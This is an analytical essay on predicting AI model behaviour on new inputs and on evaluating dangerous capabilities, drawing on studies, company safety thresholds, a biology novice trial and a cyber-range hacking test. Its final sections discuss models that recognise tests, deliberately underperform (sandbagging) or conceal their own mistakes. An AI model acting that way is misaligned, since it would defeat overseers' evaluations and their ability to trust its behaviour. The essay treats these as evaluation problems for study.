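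Sometimes models that do better on familiar inputs do worse on new ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in the tumor images and, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. For the tumor images, they repeatedly retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks, for one to ten passes through the data. In most networks, further training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals while lowering it at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

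Teney and colleagues explain how earlier studies could have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when they kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted all the networks together. Researchers who select the models with the best scores on familiar inputs may also discard the ones that would do best on new inputs. The paper doesn't establish how common the inverse pattern is, but it shows that testers can't safely assume a better benchmark score means better results elsewhere.

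When a model improves on familiar inputs but gets worse on new ones, the cause is usually a feature that helps on the familiar inputs and misleads on the new ones. If nearly all the cows in the training photos stand on grass, a model can improve its score by using the grass, but it will then do worse on photos of cows on beaches. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding one such feature can lower error on familiar inputs while raising it on new ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also cause higher accuracy on familiar inputs to go with lower accuracy on new ones.

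Such features are a problem for other statistical methods too. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs without using the right answers. The algorithms failed on datasets where an image's category was strongly linked to an irrelevant attribute. In a comparison without such strong links, their estimates had average rank correlations of .64 to .79 with the true accuracies. Statistical prediction therefore seems to work worst where models rely on misleading cues, which is also where knowing the process would help most.

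### Predicting a shortcut in advance

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted failures on new kinds of input before testing for them. They studied models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. The researchers suspected that the models used shortcuts, rules that give right answers on a test but fail on other inputs the test should represent. One possible shortcut was to say that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first.

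The researchers had good reason to suspect that models were learning a word-overlap rule, which assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 pairs supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it, so a model could do well by learning the rule and treating most of the exceptions as special cases. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which use the same words but mean different things. The researchers also considered two narrower rules. One accepts any unbroken string of words from the first sentence, so that "The senator near the lawyer danced" would imply "The lawyer danced". The other accepts any complete grammatical unit, so that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would imply "The actor slept".

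The researchers generated 30,000 pairs. The rules gave the right answer for the first half and the wrong answer for the second. All four models were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, a language model from 2018 and the best of the four, scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on pairs where the subject and object were swapped. People recruited online scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so the second half wasn't simply harder.

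The prediction was right about where the models would fail but not always about how often. BERT, for example, got 39% of one kind of word-overlap pair right, so it didn't always follow the rule. The researchers worked out a likely process from the training data and tested its consequences without looking inside any model. When they added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, the models did very well on new examples, with one exception for the model that ignores word order.

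### Equal scores and different behavior

Knowing a model's training data isn't enough to tell which process it has learned. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same MNLI data, changing only random details of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so a prediction based on one copy could have been badly wrong for another.

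D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar inputs but work differently. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

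Underspecification also affected medical models. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photos of the retina and tested them on images from five types of camera, one of which had not appeared in training. The copies' accuracy varied more on the unfamiliar camera. Two copies had similar calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Two hospitals might therefore buy copies with equally good test results, yet one might get worse predictions.

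A model of an epidemic shows how equal success on past data can leave the future open. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for an average of D days. Early in the epidemic, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

Suppose one forecaster uses β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another uses β = 0.7 and D = 2 (invented numbers). Both get a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early cases equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. More counts from the early weeks won't show which is right. A study of how long patients stay infectious would, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that real forecasters use such outside information. Here, knowing about the process can improve the forecast before the peak.

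### Measurements inside the model

For neural networks, researchers can look for comparable information in the model itself. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues of the 100 BERT copies. They could sort most of the copies into those that used word order and those that relied on word overlap by checking whether one copy's internal settings could be gradually changed into another's without a large rise in error along the way. The groups nearly matched those based on the copies' scores on the difficult sentences. However, the method only sorts the copies, so a tester still has to try some difficult sentences to learn which group to trust.

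Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict a model's behavior on new inputs from its internal activity on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify every training string correctly by checking either that it had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. On the new strings, the two rules gave different answers. For example, "())(" has two of each kind but is not properly nested, because the third parenthesis has no opening parenthesis to close.

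Some models contained attention heads (parts that select which symbols to draw on) whose activity marked where a string broke the nesting rule. These models usually applied the rule to the new strings. But when the researchers switched off the heads, they found that some had been working against the rule. The activity was still a useful sign of the rule, as thunder is of lightning in Borsboom's example. A measurement inside a model can therefore help predict its results without identifying the process that produces them.

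The experiment also exposes a weakness in the argument that a model's process determines how it performs on new inputs. A few models judged the new strings only by their first symbol. They couldn't have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect ones and these models classified almost all of those correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Even an accurate account of how these models handled familiar strings would have given the wrong prediction for new ones. To predict performance on new inputs, a researcher has to know which process the model will use on them.

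Internal causes can be better predictors in other settings. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be right in tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, internal features that helped cause the answers were better predictors than features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is compatible with the result on parentheses, because Li's team compared different models, while Huang's predicted which of a model's answers would be right.

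### Where real models fail to carry

Research on addition has produced models much like the adder with one weakness. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute any carry into a digit before it writes the digits to the right. They analyzed the model's parts and predicted that it would struggle with sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry from the units passes through several columns. Experiments confirmed that the model handled short chains of carries, as in 45 + 55, but did poorly on long ones.

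Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a similar weakness in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first examined two of the models, Mistral and Gemma, just before each wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The models' internal activity contained a fair amount of information about the second digit but little about the third. This suggested that the models look only one column ahead to determine whether to carry.

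Looking one column ahead is enough to find the first digit of 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 gives a carry. The first digit of 147 + 255 also depends on the units, because 4 + 5 is 9 and that column carries only if the units do. The researchers made five sets of 100 sums to test this. Mistral and Gemma got the first digit right 99% to 100% of the time when one column was enough, but only 71% to 86% of the time when the middle digits added up to 9.

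The prediction of how often the models would fail was less successful. Baeumel and colleagues assumed that a model would guess whenever the middle digits add up to 9, which gives an accuracy of 97.4% on the first digit if all 19 possible totals are equally common. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guessed would get about 95% on random digits. Gemma got 97% without a worked example. The models evidently did better than guessing on the difficult sums, as the smaller tests also show. The difficult sums could be correctly identified from the proposed process, but testing was needed to find out how often the models would get them wrong.

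The hypothesis was most useful for Llama-3, which writes up to three digits at a time. Llama-3 had almost no trouble with any of the three-digit sets, so those results gave no sign of a weakness. The researchers reasoned that it might still look only one digit beyond the group it was writing. They gave it six-digit sums in which a carry from the tens passed through the hundreds into the thousands, and its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. They didn't test larger models, so the results can't be used to predict how current models would do.

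### Choosing which inputs to test

Suppose someone wants to be 95% confident that an adder fails on at most 1% of all-carry sums. If she tests it on random sums and uses the bound, which multiplies the failure rate by 44, she needs about 13,200 right answers in a row. If she already suspects that long chains of carries cause trouble, she can test 300 all-carry sums instead and get the same guarantee. The larger test would include about 300 such sums anyway, so knowing something about the process lets her skip the other 12,900.

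A tester could also discover the weakness from the results alone. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) sorted the mistakes that models made on 20-digit sums and found that almost all of them involved at least three carries, with at least two in a row. This method requires a collection of mistakes but no access to the model's internals. A tester who has seen no mistakes, as with Llama-3 on three-digit sums, needs some other reason to test a particular kind of input.

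Once researchers know which inputs are hard for a model, they can also train on them. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) did this with problems that involve long chains of carrying in addition or borrowing in subtraction. After the extra training, most of its small models correctly answered more than 99.999% of problems with 5 to 15 digits, including sums like 555,555,555 + 444,444,448.

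Sometimes nobody can test the new inputs in time, because they don't exist yet or a mistake would do too much harm. A partial account of the process may then be the best evidence available. If the shopkeeper learns that her till's table stops at $10,000, she knows to add up a larger order herself, even if no customer has ever placed one.

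## Why claims about dangerous capabilities are usually about results

Companies and governments have to decide which precautions a model needs, but they cannot let people try to start an epidemic to see whether the model helps. They instead test the model on safer tasks and infer what harm it could do.

Claims about dangerous capabilities are usually about results, because harm depends on what somebody achieves. A model that helps a beginner make a biological weapon does the same harm whether it copied the instructions from its training data or worked them out. Even if Block is right that a machine isn't intelligent if it just looks up its replies in a stored table, a table that contained working plans for an attack would be as dangerous as an expert with the same plans. Defining these capabilities by process could make people less safe, since a company could call a model harmless on the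 grounds that it doesn't really understand biology.

### How companies word their thresholds

Several AI companies publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

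The table classifies thresholds from three companies. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's comes from *Path to Astra*, a September 1, 2026 statement that explains why the company's model Astra counts as Critical. The last row gives the general aim of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses to set its capability levels.

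| Threshold | Central wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to get and use them | Outcome |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Outcome |
| Anthropic, automated research | It can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams | Outcome |
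| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It has wide access and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Mixed |
| OpenAI, Critical level for cybersecurity | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" | Outcome |
| Google, capability levels in general | They address "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of models | Outcome |

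Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most explicit about results. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model doesn't need to have a specialist's knowledge or way of thinking, as long as the team can do the work without a specialist.

OpenAI's reference to previously unknown flaws restricts the task. A model that finds such a flaw meets this part of the definition, whatever method it used. The reference may look like a condition on the process because it excludes a model that only looks up known flaws, but it does this by limiting which flaws count.

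One way to reach Anthropic's research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, if automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. To apply this test, Anthropic would need to know why progress sped up, but not how the models do their research.

The threshold for misaligned AI (systems with goals their developers didn't intend) covers both a result and a process. The result is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and words such as "goal-directed" and "subterfuge" describe how the system would bring it about. The February 2025 version of Google's framework also combined the two. One of its levels concerned instrumental reasoning (reasoning about how to reach a goal) that could give a model enough awareness of its situation and stealth to undermine human control. The 2026 version merges the misalignment domain with AI research, according to the commentary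 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Manipulation, which has risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), is another difficult case. An honest argument and a manipulative one can leave a listener with the same belief, so part of what makes manipulation wrong is the method. Measuring only how many people changed their minds would not distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

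Most of these thresholds are incomplete as outcome definitions because they don't specify the range of tasks, the scoring rule or the success rate. "Significantly help" could mean raising a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves a lot to the judgment of the company that wants to release the model. The commentary on Google's framework criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

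### A trial with 153 novices

A model's test results may not predict real harm. A model can answer questions about laboratory work better than experts do and still be of little use to a beginner who contaminates her samples. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory with people who had almost no laboratory experience.

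Researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked without human guidance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

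The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

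Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, the task where the models seemed most useful, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = .059). People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is unclear from the thresholds whether making success 1.4 times as likely counts as "significant help".

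The trial measures results without a theory of how the models answer, but the participants' chats help explain the results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often got the genetic sequences and materials wrong. A later model that makes fewer such mistakes might help a beginner much more, so the trial can't show that current models are safe.

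Even this trial differs from a real attempt in ways that could make its estimate too high or too low. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would defeat many beginners. But they had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. A determined person with more practice might get more out of the same model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

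### A simulated company network

In cybersecurity, the model can do the whole task itself, so a test can come closer to the harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in.

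In this test, a model had to find a route that the designers had not planted, which affects what the test can show. When designers plant a route, they know the puzzle has a solution and may unintentionally make it resemble puzzles from the model's training data.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs it completed, before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

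According to the AI Security Institute, the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. It closely fits part of the definition of Critical, because the models attacked a well-protected system without human help. But the definition refers to many such systems, and the Institute tested one. Twelve successes in a row allow 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78% (.05^(1/12) ≈ .78). They don't support a similar conclusion about a different network, just as solving one physics problem 12 times wouldn't show that a student can solve most physics problems. OpenAI also based its rating on its own evaluations.

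The conditions favored the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. The Institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse to carry out attacks, and it warns that the results don't describe the public versions.

Testing without safeguards is still right for some questions, because a criminal who steals a model or gets around its safeguards can use whatever abilities remain. A company that wants to know what its ordinary customers could do should test with the safeguards on. The lack of defenders in the test is a more serious problem for either question, since a security team might notice an intruder within five hours. Adding a working security team would help.

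### Time horizons

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a more general measure of what models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

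The calculation resembles the item response model from the second section, with the logarithm of human working time as an item's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and s sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and s is 0.7 (invented numbers), the model completes half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

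Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. They also found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models have far longer horizons.

A time horizon is an outcome measure, since it depends only on whether the model completes the tasks. It does not measure how long a model can keep working. A model may finish in a few minutes a task that takes a skilled person ten hours. GPT-6.2 Astra spent 5 hours and 18 minutes on Zero Energy, but we cannot infer anything about its time horizon from that figure unless somebody also measures how long a skilled person would take.

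A model's horizon also depends on whom the testers timed, because someone who knows a program well may fix a fault several times faster than an equally skilled programmer who has never seen it. Most of the tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria. A real project may require someone to notice that the instructions are wrong or to persuade a colleague to help, so a horizon measured on these tasks could overstate what a model can do in real projects.

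The estimates also become less certain as models improve. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty with abilities above the top of their scale.

### What a success and a failure can prove

A model that breaks into a network once, without help, can break into that network at least sometimes. The tester has to check that the success is genuine, for example that nobody left the password in the prompt, but she doesn't need to know how the model did it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time. A failure shows that a capability is absent only if the elicitation was good enough to bring out the model's best performance.

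An accountant needs a model that succeeds reliably, but an attacker may be satisfied with much less if failed attempts are cheap and nobody notices them. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − .95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A 50% time horizon can therefore understate the danger. The curve in the invented example above gives a time horizon of one hour at 50% success and about 18 hours at 5%. Rare successes matter less when a single failure would alert the defenders or use up scarce materials.

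Repeated failures don't prove that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails twelve times in a row, its success rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The failures also put no upper bound on its success rate with better prompts or further training. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is more informative than most, because the Astra models' successes show that the test was solvable and the software worked. Sol, the older model, may still have needed different instructions.

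When the claim is that a model helps people, a positive claim can be as hard to establish as a negative one. Evaluators need a comparison group, because they are measuring the difference between two success rates. In the biology trial, five participants completed the central tasks without a language model, so the four who did so with one don't prove that the models helped.

OpenAI's statements about Astra show how a company can act before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. Two weeks later, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had them. The first statement requires only a lack of strong evidence that the capabilities are absent, while the second requires evidence that the model has them. A company that waited for the second before taking precautions would in effect treat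 gaps in its testing as evidence that the model was safe.

The survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, address elicitation. Testers can check whether their elicitation is adequate by giving the model more attempts, better tools or further training. If its results keep improving, the earlier failures were poor evidence that it lacked the capability. Results that level off are stronger evidence of inability, but someone may still find a better method after the model's release.

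### Where the process matters again

Knowing why a model fails can help justify the claim that it can't do something. If researchers establish that a model lacks information that every route to a certain weapon requires, they have a reason to expect it to fail even with prompts nobody has tried. A list of failed attempts can't provide that reason on its own. The claim is still about results, and the model's process is only evidence for it. The argument would no longer hold if a user could supply the missing information or the model could look it up.

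What models cannot do is an important part of current safety arguments. Anthropic expects that a company's case that its models will not commit sabotage may at first rely heavily on their limited capabilities. As models improve, it expects the case to depend more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. The absence of that tendency is much harder to establish from results, partly because a model may behave differently when it thinks somebody is testing it.

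Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A model that recognizes a test might behave the same way it would have otherwise. But good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence about real use, because the test may not represent the situations that matter. This is a problem of prediction under distribution shift, and the model's suspicion of being tested is one of the things that may change between the test and real use.

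If a model often suspects a test during evaluations, it also matters how often it suspects one in real use. If it does so nearly everywhere, its suspicion can't explain a difference between its behavior in tests and outside them, but a model that suspects tests accurately could in principle behave well only when somebody is checking. Making tests more realistic would help, although a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The experiment with planted hints showed that written reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer.

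A model that recognizes tests could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its low score would then understate what it can do. Further training on the task may reveal the ability, because the training rewards success. Researchers could also study the model's internal process to support a claim about results. They could look for signs that the model represents the situation as a test, alter that representation and see whether the score rises.

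Claims about intentions are different because they are partly claims about the process that produced the result. Suppose a model deletes a record of its own mistake while tidying up some files. It may have been hiding the mistake, or it may have deleted every old file without regard to the contents. The record is lost in both cases, but only the first is concealment.

More results can help distinguish these explanations. A tester can check whether the model also deletes harmless old records, and whether it keeps the damaging record when somebody else made the mistake. If it deletes only records of its own mistakes, concealment becomes much more likely. But the model could instead have learned a narrow habit from training examples in which people happened to want such records removed.

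Someone could define an intention entirely by how behavior changes across such conditions, as Harding and Sharadin do with "trying". The intention would then be an outcome-defined construct, though a complicated one. A tester would still have trouble applying the definition, because the most important conditions include those in which the model is sure that nobody is watching, and she can't easily arrange them. Evidence about what happens inside the model could help her, provided researchers had shown on other cases that it predicts what the model does.
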